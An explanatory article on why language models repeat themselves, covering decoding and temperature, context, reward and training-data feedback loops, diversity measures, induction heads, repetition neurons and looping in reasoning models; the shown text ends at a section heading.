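# Self-reinforcing patterns in language models: how repeated outputs become default responses

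## What would it mean for a language model to have a habit?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing so that it can compute how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Regular users of ChatGPT and other chat assistants, which run on such models, tend to notice repetition, such as the same joke coming back week after week or the heroine of every story having the same name. Some repetitions grow from one release to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a "strange habit" of putting more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors.

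In a language model, a habit is a response that the model gives by default, even where it fits badly, because context or training has raised its probability. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. Some habits arise through self-reinforcement, a feedback process in which producing an output makes the same output more likely later. A model can also repeat itself without feedback. If training has made one joke far more probable than all the others, the model will tell that joke repeatedly. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how a model produces text and where its probabilities come from.

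### One token at a time

A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding program chooses one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program chooses a token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens.

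Each token a model chooses changes the probability distribution for every token after it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, points out a mismatch between training, where the model predicts each token from the real text before it, and use, where it predicts from its own earlier choices. One weak choice can then lead to text of a kind that was rare in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

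The decoding program can always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before computing the probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

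Suppose that a user asks for a joke and that the model has only four, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For simplicity, let each joke be a single token. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the probabilities and gets 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52. The favourite now has 0.49/0.52, or 94%. At temperature 2 the program takes square roots instead, and the favourite falls to 47%. Greedy decoding tells it every time. The model is the same in all these cases, so a user who keeps getting one joke cannot tell from that alone how much of the repetition comes from the model and how much from the settings. (Real jokes run to many tokens, and temperature acts at each of them, so the sums for whole answers are less neat.)

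### Context and weights

A language model's output probabilities depend on its context and its weights. The context is the text in front of the model at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, but ordinary use does not. A phrase in the context can influence the rest of the conversation, but that influence ends when a new conversation starts empty. Some products save notes from old conversations and paste them into new ones, which adds to the context without changing the weights. A phrase that has changed the weights affects every conversation anyone has with the model afterwards.

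Developers set the weights in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the sequence, which starts with a base model trained only to predict text, first on about 6 trillion tokens and then on another 100 billion. A base model isn't trained to act as an assistant, so if a user types a question, it may well continue with a second question, as in an exam paper.

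Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two other language models. In preference training, which comes next, developers supply pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 200,000 such pairs.

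In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Papers on this stage usually call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Many developers add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, but the Olmo 3 developers left it out. They also trained a set of models called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO in between, so this order of stages is common but not required.

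In the imitation stages somebody else has fixed the text in advance. In reinforcement learning the model's own output decides what it trains on.

### Three loops

An output can come back to a model by three routes, and it helps to give each a name.

The context loop runs within one session. Each phrase the model produces joins the context and shifts the probabilities of what comes next. In Raschka's example, a model has written "The main reason is" twice, so a third copy would continue a pattern already in the text. The decoding program does not check whether a paragraph has begun to repeat itself.

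The reward loop runs during reinforcement learning. The model samples an answer, the checker or a scoring model approves it, and the weight update makes that answer more probable. The model then samples it more often in the next round, which gives it more chances to be rewarded. An answer that the model never samples gets no reward, however good it is.

In the training-data loop, developers collect a model's outputs and use them to train a later model. The context loop takes seconds, but this one takes months and can't be cleared by opening a new conversation. The loops can also combine. In OpenAI's account of the goblins, answers rewarded during reinforcement learning later became examples for fine-tuning.

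In the training-data loop, the text a model produces raises probabilities in its successors, not in the model itself, so the feedback occurs across a line of models. When an unrelated model elsewhere is trained on the outputs of one company's model, a phrase spreads without becoming more likely in the model it came from. Writing Olmo 3's example answers, for instance, did not change the two models that wrote them.

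### A test for feedback

Feedback requires that producing a response make the model more likely to produce that response later than if it had produced something else under otherwise identical conditions.

For the context loop, an experimenter can make this comparison directly by replacing the phrase in a conversation with another of similar length and comparing the probabilities in the two versions. For the other loops, the clean experiment is to train the model twice, once with the outputs and once without them, which is very expensive at the scale of a commercial model. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect. A rise in a phrase's frequency is weak evidence by itself, because the developer may have changed the standing instructions or users may have begun to ask different questions.

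A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, fails the test across separate conversations, however repetitive its outputs are. If the model with four jokes is asked for a joke 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation, it will tell its most likely joke about 700 times. The probability of that joke on the next request will still be exactly 0.7. The distribution is narrow, but telling the jokes doesn't reinforce anything. Feedback during training may have produced the 0.7, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

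For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes in early 2023 by repeatedly asking ChatGPT for one, using ten differently worded requests. Twenty-five jokes accounted for 917 of them, and the top four for about half. The joke about the scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field" appeared 140 times. Jentzsch and Kersting sent each request in a new, empty conversation, so no joke could have influenced the next. They had suspected that ChatGPT might be reading from a fixed list, but the frequencies were much less even than random picks from a list would have produced, which counted against that. Their experiment found a narrow distribution but leaves open how it came about.

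The pattern also appears in later models. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and found that a few names, such as Elara and Elias, recurred across separate stories. This too is narrowness, since a model writing a new story in a new conversation has no access to the names in its earlier ones.

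An extreme case of habit is usually called mode collapse, where a model concentrates its answers on one or a few of the many acceptable ones. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has not collapsed, because the question has only one acceptable answer.

### Measuring variety

The oldest measure of how narrow a distribution is, entropy, is defined as H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. For the four jokes, it is 0.94 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Few people have an intuition for nats, so it is easier to take the exponential, which gives the effective number of answers, or the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the observed ones. This is about 2.6 for the jokes, compared with 4 if all four were equally likely and 1 if the model told only one. At temperature 0.5,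 the effective number in this example drops to about 1.3.

A related measure is the probability that two random draws match, which gives more weight to common answers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues apply it to character names and found that, before they applied any remedy, two characters drawn at random from the same batch of stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. A pool of about fourteen equally common names would give the same rate.

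Both measures require someone to decide when two answers are the same, and a model's answers can look far more varied if only exact matches count. When Jentzsch and Kersting removed exact duplicates from their 1,008 jokes, 348 remained. When they also ignored opening remarks and formatting differences, 128 remained. They arrived at their list of 25 only after grouping different wordings of the same pun.

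Sentence embeddings make it possible to measure variety without sorting answers into groups. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. Karouzos and colleagues sample 16 answers to each prompt and average one minus the cosine over all pairs. An average of zero means that all the answers have the same meaning, and a value near one means that they have little in common. The researchers also use these similarities to compute the Vendi Score, a version of the effective number that is 1 for 16 identical answers and 16 for answers with nothing in common. Two wordings of the bicycle joke would count as only slightly more than one joke. The main weakness is that the embedding model may give similar vectors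 to opposing claims, such as "the tax should rise" and "the tax should fall". Karouzos and colleagues also run a classifier that detects whether one answer contradicts another, which can catch such differences.

For questions with a checkable answer, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the four jokes are instead four solutions to a mathematics problem, and one of the unlikely ones is right. A single sample finds it 10% of the time, and 16 samples find it 81% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the correct solution's probability falls to about 2%, and 16 samples find it only 27% of the time. If the most likely solution is right, the same temperature change raises the success rate of a single attempt from 70% to 94%. Concentrating probability on the most likely answer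 can therefore improve single attempts on some problems and make repeated sampling less likely to find a correct answer on others, even in the same model.

Pass@k reflects variety only when variety helps a model reach the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model got 56% right with greedy decoding and the finished Think model got 93%, but all their models reached 94 to 97% when given 16 attempts. The models therefore score about the same on pass@16, even if some have more ways of solving a problem than others.

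### The psychologist's habit

In psychology, a habit is a response that persists even when its outcome is no longer wanted. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain the standard test in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less desirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with nausea, and return it to the lever, which no longer delivers food. The rat presses less if its training was moderate but keeps pressing if its training was long, and this persistence counts as the habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, argue that persistence rules out only one explanation, and that the experimenter must also show that the stimulus controls the response.

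The effect is hard to produce in people. Across five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, longer training did not make healthy volunteers less flexible. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that many apparent habits in such experiments come from participants who still wanted the reward.

The comparison between human habits and language models holds best for how a response gains strength. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, draw on two principles from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. His law of effect says that people repeat actions that brought a reward, and his law of exercise says that they repeat what they have done before, rewarded or not. A combination of the two fitted the choices of 70 volunteers in a grid game better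 than reward-seeking alone. The reward loop resembles the law of effect, while the context loop is closer to the law of exercise, because no one rewards the language model between one copy of a phrase and the next.

The comparison with a rat pressing a lever for food, which it may or may not still want, fails because a deployed model has no reward to devalue. Its rewards were part of training, and it receives none when it answers. The nearest equivalent is an instruction, such as a user telling the model that she has heard the scarecrow joke and wants a different one. If the model tells it again, the response has persisted where it was unwanted, though the model may simply be bad at following instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their human volunteers. The request also puts the word "scarecrow" into the context, where it can affect the next joke.

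## Why does a repeated phrase become more likely to be repeated again?

Early language models could write a few sensible sentences, repeat one of them, and then keep repeating it until they reached their length limit. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) made this failure widely known and described it as a positive feedback loop, in which each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more likely.

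In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They gave it the opening of a passage about a lunar crater and let it continue with greedy decoding. The model wrote one sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. Only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the sentence just before them, so the model can't have learned this behaviour simply by imitating how often people repeat themselves.

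### Copying a sentence by hand

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues fed the model up to 100 consecutive copies of a sentence and recorded the probability of each token in the next copy. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 strings of random words.

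The model can produce loops without help, but it does not loop every time, and its copies often differ slightly, which spoils a token-by-token comparison. Pasting in the copies avoided these problems and also let the researchers test sentences that the model would never have written.

Their main measure is the average token probability in a copy. For a sentence of L tokens x₁ to x_L that already stands in the context n times, it is

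TP(n) = (1/L) Σ P(x_i | n copies of the sentence, x₁ … x_{i−1}),

where the sum runs over the L tokens. They also counted the tokens that had become more probable than they were in the first copy, and the tokens that were, in addition, the model's top choice. The last count matters most for greedy decoding.

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three collections. As the copies accumulated, the average probability rose with almost no dips and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect.

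Sentences that were more likely to begin with rose in probability faster and reached a higher final level. When the Wikipedia sentences were sorted into five equal groups by starting probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so the sentences it produces are the most prone to repetition.

Sampling from the same model produced hardly any loops. Under greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations repeated earlier ones, compared with 1.1% in human text. With top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability (here 90%), the figure was 1.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because sampled sentences start out less probable, and so are reinforced less, and because a random choice eventually departs from the earlier copy, after which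 the two contexts no longer match. The loop therefore needs both the model's rising probabilities and a decoding rule that always picks the most likely token.

The effect also appears when a model writes freely, without any pasted text. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, generated text with GPT-2 XL, a model with under two billion weights. Each time a sequence of tokens recurred, they checked whether the model had given it a higher probability than at its previous occurrence. With greedy decoding, four-token repeats that had become more probable accounted for 38% of the positions in the text. With top-p sampling they accounted for 2%, though part of this gap arises because sampled text contains fewer repeats.

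### From a token to a whole sentence

A small increase in the probability of each token can make a model much more likely to repeat a whole sentence, because the probability of copying the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, sampling copies the whole sentence about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each has a probability of 0.99, this rises to about 90%.

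The same sums show how long a loop lasts. Suppose that the probability of a full copy stays at 35%. The model will then produce about half an extra copy on average before it breaks off. At 90% it will produce about nine. In practice the probability grows with each copy, so a model that gets through the first few repetitions becomes much less likely to escape. (These figures assume that all ten tokens are equally probable. If they vary around the same average, a full copy is less likely, because one improbable token is enough to break it.)

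Greedy decoding makes the transition to repetition abrupt. A token with a probability of 0.4 is certain to be chosen if every other token is below 0.4. Once each token of the earlier sentence is the most probable one at its position, the model copies the whole sentence. Another copy normally makes those tokens even more probable, so the model keeps copying.

### A single shared token

Self-reinforcement doesn't require whole sentences to repeat. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) first repeated whole sentences, as earlier work had. After several copies of "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, would continue "Answer is" with "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept some tokens in each copy and replaced the rest with random ones. For example, keeping "Apple", "is" and "red" might produce "Apple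 there is red", "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red".

Reinforcement appeared even when the lines shared only one token. When two shared tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. It rose to about 0.2 when random tokens separated them, and the number of random tokens made little difference. The more tokens the lines shared, the stronger the effect, because each token strengthened its links with all the later ones. Yan and colleagues call this token co-occurrence reinforcement.

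The experiments with random replacements also address a weakness in the pasted-copy experiment. A context with twenty copies of a sentence is much longer than a context with one, and length alone might make a model's predictions sharper. But when lines were the same length, the amount of reinforcement still depended on how many tokens they shared, and length cannot explain that difference.

Xu and colleagues found only weak reinforcement for strings of random words, whereas Yan and colleagues saw the probability of such strings rise from near zero to near 1. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the models. Theirs had up to 65 billion weights and had trained on up to trillions of tokens, while the earlier model, used by Xu and colleagues, had trained on some hundred million. The earlier model was also small, with 750 million weights according to its makers and 150 million according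 to Yan and colleagues.

This kind of reinforcement is often useful. Developers and users commonly show a model a few worked examples before the real question, and the model picks up the task from them without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Yan and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions by scrambling the question and answer texts in the examples, leaving only the format, such as the option letters and the word "Answer:". LLaMA-65B still answered only with A, B, C or D, so the repeated format was enough to show it what kind of reply to give.

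The same links can also cause mistakes. In one case, LLaMA-65B had to decide whether a piece of financial news was positive. It answered "True" for a report that circulation revenue had fallen by 5%, probably because "True" had followed "Answer:" in the examples.

### Newer and larger models

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues described self-reinforcement in large models as a conjecture. In experiments published the same year, Yan and colleagues found it at every size of two model families, from 125 million to 65 billion weights. The most extensive recent test is in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026), which covers 26 models from seven families, the largest with 72 billion weights.

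In 2025, Niu and colleagues introduced the term "contextual entrainment" for a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has appeared in its context, relevant or not. If a prompt reads "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?", the first sentence makes "France" a more probable answer. Liu and Chu extended the measurement to whole sentences. They placed a sentence before a question and calculated how much this raised the average log-probability of that sentence's tokens as a reply.

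They found entrainment in large and small models, with true and false sentences, and with factual and opinion questions. In one test, they put an opinion on one subject, such as immigration, before a survey question on another, such as the importance of family. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the average log-probability of repeating the irrelevant opinion rose by 3.91, making a typical token in it about 50 times more probable. For the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 32 billion weights, it rose by 3.35, making a typical token about 28 times more probable.

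Adding a sentence to a prompt can also make other replies more likely. Liu and Chu therefore measured the change for a sentence that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question. That sentence gained between 0.4 and 1.0, depending on the model, so most of the increase for the copied sentence came from its appearing in the prompt.

Liu and Chu used a single copy of a sentence that usually came from a fixed template or another language model, GPT-5.4, so they measured the first step of the loop. The model's probabilities depend on the text in its context, not on who put it there. Entrainment becomes self-reinforcement when the model repeats a sentence it wrote itself.

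Post-training barely changed entrainment, the model's tendency to assign extra probability to a sentence it has just read. Averaged over 16 types of factual question, entrainment was 2.11 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.14 in the instruction-following version. Post-training did much more to help the model answer correctly after reading a false statement. When a statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" came before the question, accuracy fell from 79% to 22% in the base version, but only from 79% to 55% in the instruction-following version.

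The evidence on model size seems to conflict. Liu and Chu found that entrainment mostly weakens as models grow, although entrainment by false statements rose slightly, while Yan and colleagues found that reinforcement becomes stronger. But Liu and Chu recorded the increase after one copy of a meaningful sentence, whereas Yan and colleagues mostly recorded the probability reached after ten or twenty repetitions, often of random tokens. Larger models may well respond less to a single irrelevant sentence and more to a repeated pattern. This is a guess, because neither paper compares the two situations in the same models.

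All 26 models have open weights, and the newest families date from 2025. The results do not cover the most capable commercial systems of 2026.

### Induction heads

The experiments so far look only at the text given to the model and the probabilities it produces. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model that copy text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each available position a weight, and the weights add up to one. The positions that best match what the head responds to get the largest weights. The feed-forward network then processes the information at each position separately.

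In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) illustrates this with the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", where the natural continuation is "c". In an early layer, another attention head adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the second and third "c" are both marked as following an "e". At the final "e", the induction head gives high weight to those two positions and copies their token forward, which raises the logit of "c" as the next token. After the model outputs "c", the same process raises the logit of "d", which followed "c" earlier, and the repetition continues.

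A calculation with invented numbers shows why more copies should strengthen this process, but only up to a point. Suppose that a matching position gets 50 times the weight of any other, that each copy of a sentence has ten tokens, one of them a match, and that 100 unrelated tokens come before the first copy. With one copy in the context, the match receives 50/(50 + 9 + 100), or 31%, of the head's attention. With five copies, the matches together receive 63%, and with twenty they receive 78%. The share can never exceed 50/59, or 85%, because each new copy also adds nine tokens that do not match. The share rises quickly and then levels off, the same general shape as the curve that Xu and colleagues measured, although a real model has hundreds of heads and its matches are rarely this clear-cut.

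The conversion from logits to probabilities may also explain why likely sentences are reinforced more. When a head adds a fixed amount to a token's logit, it multiplies the token's odds by a fixed factor. If the factor is 20, a token that started at 1% rises to 17%, while one that started at 20% rises to 83%. The same increase makes the second token the top choice, but the first may still be much less likely than another token.

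Induction heads cannot be the whole mechanism. In the prompt about Paris and Tokyo, "France" follows "part of", but the question does not end with those words, so a strict induction head has no match to complete. It also has no match when lines of random tokens share a single word that follows a different word each time. Some looser mechanism must also make tokens more likely merely because they have already occurred.

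To find the responsible heads, Liu and Chu attached an adjustable switch to each attention head and trained the switches to make the model's ordinary answer more probable than the copied sentence, with a penalty for every head turned off. They did this separately for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in, and selected the heads turned off in at least half of the runs. These made up 2 to 4% of all heads. Turning them off reduced average entrainment in six models from 2.02 to 1.11, whereas turning off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

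With these heads turned off, the models' accuracy on questions without a misleading sentence dropped by 2.3 percentage points on average, less than when random heads were turned off, and their accuracy on questions with such a sentence rose by 3.8 points. Turning off the heads chosen for one particular kind of fact removed more of the entrainment, almost all of it, but lowered accuracy on questions without a misleading sentence by 6.8 points. Copying from the context seems to use some of the same parts of the model as retrieving facts.

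### Repetition neurons and features

Hiraoka and Inui studied the individual units, called neurons, in the models' feed-forward networks. They collected 1,000 texts with loops from each of four models with between 1.8 billion and 3 billion weights. For every neuron, they compared average activity over the 30 tokens before the loop with that over the loop's first 30 tokens. A small number of neurons became far more active once the repetition started, and their activity kept growing as it continued. The last layer had the most of these neurons, and a second cluster appeared around the middle layers.

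To test whether neurons that become active during repetition also contribute to it, Hiraoka and Inui set those neurons' activity to zero from the start of the loop in 100 new texts. The number of texts with loops fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, while switching off random neurons had a much smaller effect. The researchers estimate that the repetition-linked neurons account for about 30% of the repetition problem.

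They also did the reverse, adding activity to the neurons while a model was writing normally. In a text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then began to reproduce sentences from before the intervention. This fits the idea that the neurons promote copying in general, not just repetition of the latest word. However, adding activity to random neurons also caused many loops, so part of the result comes from disturbing the model at all.

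Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, studied features instead of neurons, which are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features. Because only a few features are active at any moment, researchers can often tell what each one responds to. Yao and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified one feature at a time and scored the generated text from 0 to 1 by how much its words repeated. They classified a feature as a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4.

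When researchers amplified all the repetition features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's repetition score on questions that ask for a list rose from 0.25 to 0.66. Switching those features off lowered the score to 0.18, while amplifying an equal number of other features left it almost unchanged, at 0.27. The researchers had chosen the features because amplifying them produced repetition, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems. Switching them off is a fairer test because it played no part in the selection. Its effect was clearest where the model had already been repeating itself. On a set of simple factual questions, the score barely moved, from 0.15 to 0.14.

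Many of the features that appeared in more than one set of questions related to names, times or mathematics. This makes it harder to say what a repetition feature is. If researchers force a feature for names to stay active, the model may repeat names because the feature keeps it on that subject, rather than because a mechanism detects and extends copies.

### The same loop by two routes

Xu and colleagues began with sentences that were already in the context. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether a loop that a model starts by itself works the same way as one it picks up from a repetitive prompt. They used Pythia, a family of research models, at three sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and report most of their results for the 1.4-billion-weight version. They gave it the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it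 continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases.

For each loop, they then built a second prompt containing only the repeated passage, written twice. The model continued both prompts with exactly the same text. With the first prompt, it had started the loop after ordinary prose, while with the second it was extending a pattern already in the prompt.

The output was the same in both cases, but its probabilities differed. After ordinary prose, the looping text was highly probable from its first appearance. In the artificial prompt, it was improbable at first and became much more probable around the second copy. Some of this difference comes from the design, because the artificial prompt removes the preceding text that had made the passage likely. By the later copies, both kinds of loop had reached similarly high probabilities.

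The attention heads also behaved differently in the natural and artificial loops. Two heads favoured copying in both, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only after a delay of about two copies. Another head pushed strongly towards repetition in the natural loops, and a different one did so in the artificial loops. Many of the remaining heads slightly favoured repetition in the natural loops, while in the artificial loops most had no effect and some worked against it.

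Mahaut and Franzon propose that a natural loop may begin by one mechanism and continue by another. Some ordinary process in the model first makes a phrase so probable that it appears twice. The two copies are then enough of a pattern for the copying heads to continue. If so, switching off the copying heads would weaken a loop that is under way but would not stop the model from starting one. This may partly explain why none of the interventions on neurons removed all the loops.

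When the prompt already contained several copies of a text, a model with an artificial prompt kept repeating it even when top-p sampling allowed a wide choice. With a natural prompt, the model repeated itself less, and the repeated text varied more. The two kinds of loop differed less in the smallest Pythia model, and Mahaut and Franzon ran the largest at reduced numerical precision, so the evidence for separate mechanisms comes mainly from one model of modest size.

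### Where the tendency is learned

No programmer writes an induction head into a model. Training produces it, so there must be something about the training that rewards copying.

One explanation is that models learn to repeat from repetition in their training text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) sorted the texts in each of five collections by how often they repeated pairs of words, split each collection into six parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and they produced over ten times as much as their training text contained. Much of the repetition in the training text was in good writing. For example, a well-written passage about army uniforms may mention rows of buttons and the ranks of generals several times.

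Repetitive texts may differ from others in many ways, so correlation alone can't show that the repetition itself is the cause. Li and colleagues therefore kept the full training text but randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, so that it had to predict what came next without them. On Wikitext-103, the share of repeated word pairs in the model's greedy output fell from 47% to 10%, but only to 38% when they hid words at random. The share in human writing from the same collection is 3.6%. Hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22 to 28.

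They checked whether this carried over to larger models. In the OPT family, repetition dropped sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion weights but improved little after that, and the 66-billion-weight version still repeated itself a lot. They also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, whose greedy output originally contained 48% repeated pairs. This fell to 15% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, but was 54% after training on instruction data they built from Wikipedia text. This suggests that instruction training doesn't reduce repetition by itself, though the two datasets differ in more than their repetitiveness.

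In a second explanation, Jian Guan and Minlie Huang argued in 2023 that models learn simple repetitive patterns early in training, before the subtler patterns they need to stop repeating. "A word that has just appeared will appear again" is an easy rule that works often enough to reduce prediction errors, whereas recognizing that a paragraph has made its point requires some grasp of its content. This explanation fits the finding that small models loop more. It fits less well with Yan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement grew with model size, because better models should rely less on copying if it is only a crude early rule.

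The third explanation is that copying helps models predict text, and that loops occur when they copy inappropriately. In 5.7 billion tokens from the English Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the probability of a word coming next rose with each previous occurrence within a stretch of up to 1,024 tokens. An article that has mentioned Gaara four times is probably about Gaara, so a model that raises the probability of the name will predict the article better. On this view, larger models show stronger reinforcement because they have learned this property of text more thoroughly.

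The first and third explanations are more alike than they appear. By hiding repeated phrases, Li and colleagues removed the material from which a model learns to copy. Predictions then got worse, as we would expect if copying is useful. Their experiment is the best evidence that the tendency comes from repetition in the training text, but it does not show that this repetition is a defect to remove. The argument about learning order could also be true, as an explanation of why models learn to copy so early, but it explains the least about models that have finished a long training.

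A skill learned from sensible repetition can lead a model to repeat a sentence fifty times, possibly because its prediction is reasonable for the text it has been given. People rarely write a sentence twice in a row, but a document that already contains the same line five times is probably a song, a form or a computer log, so a sixth copy is likely. Yan and colleagues counted single tokens, not whole sentences, so their figures do not establish this. If this explanation is right, the repetition is a case of exposure bias, since the model learned from other people's text and is now continuing its own. Five copies would be good evidence about a document that somebody else wrote, but here the model produced them itself, perhaps after one unlucky choice of word, and it predicts the next sentence as if somebody else had written them.

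## Why do reasoning models and long conversations get stuck?

Self-reinforcement explains why a model stays in a loop better than it explains why the model first goes back to something it has already written. This second question is hard to avoid with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often for thousands of words. This chain of thought enters the context like any other output, and its frequent restatements, second thoughts and fresh starts give the model many opportunities to repeat itself. Looping had become less severe as ordinary chat models improved, but it returned with reasoning models, and most developers advise against running their reasoning models at low temperature.

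### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happens. They gave nine open-weight reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. They counted an answer as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Counting any ten-token string that appeared ten times raised the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the model had good reason to repeat.

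With greedy decoding, every reasoning model looped on some problems, and smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family. Among versions of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-weight model looped 76% of the time and the 32-billion-weight model 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that its developers used supervised fine-tuning to train it on chains of thought written by the larger model. OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

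A student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in what it learned. Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems, apparently because they often found the answer and then kept saying they were about to present it.

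In one case the researchers compared student and teacher in the same context. The problem was to find the probability that, when twelve letters are sorted into six two-letter words, the alphabetically last word contains a G. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the possible pairings correctly, then restated endlessly that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its chain of thought just before the final loop and had both models continue from there with greedy decoding, five times each because small computational differences can change the output. The student looped all five times and the teacher never did, although some of the teacher's continuations contained counting errors. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to look for useful insights into the problem. GPT-5 found such insights in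 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

Both models had the same repetitive text in their context, so that text alone can't explain why only the student got stuck. This comparison covers only one problem, but it is the most direct in the paper.

### The easy step back

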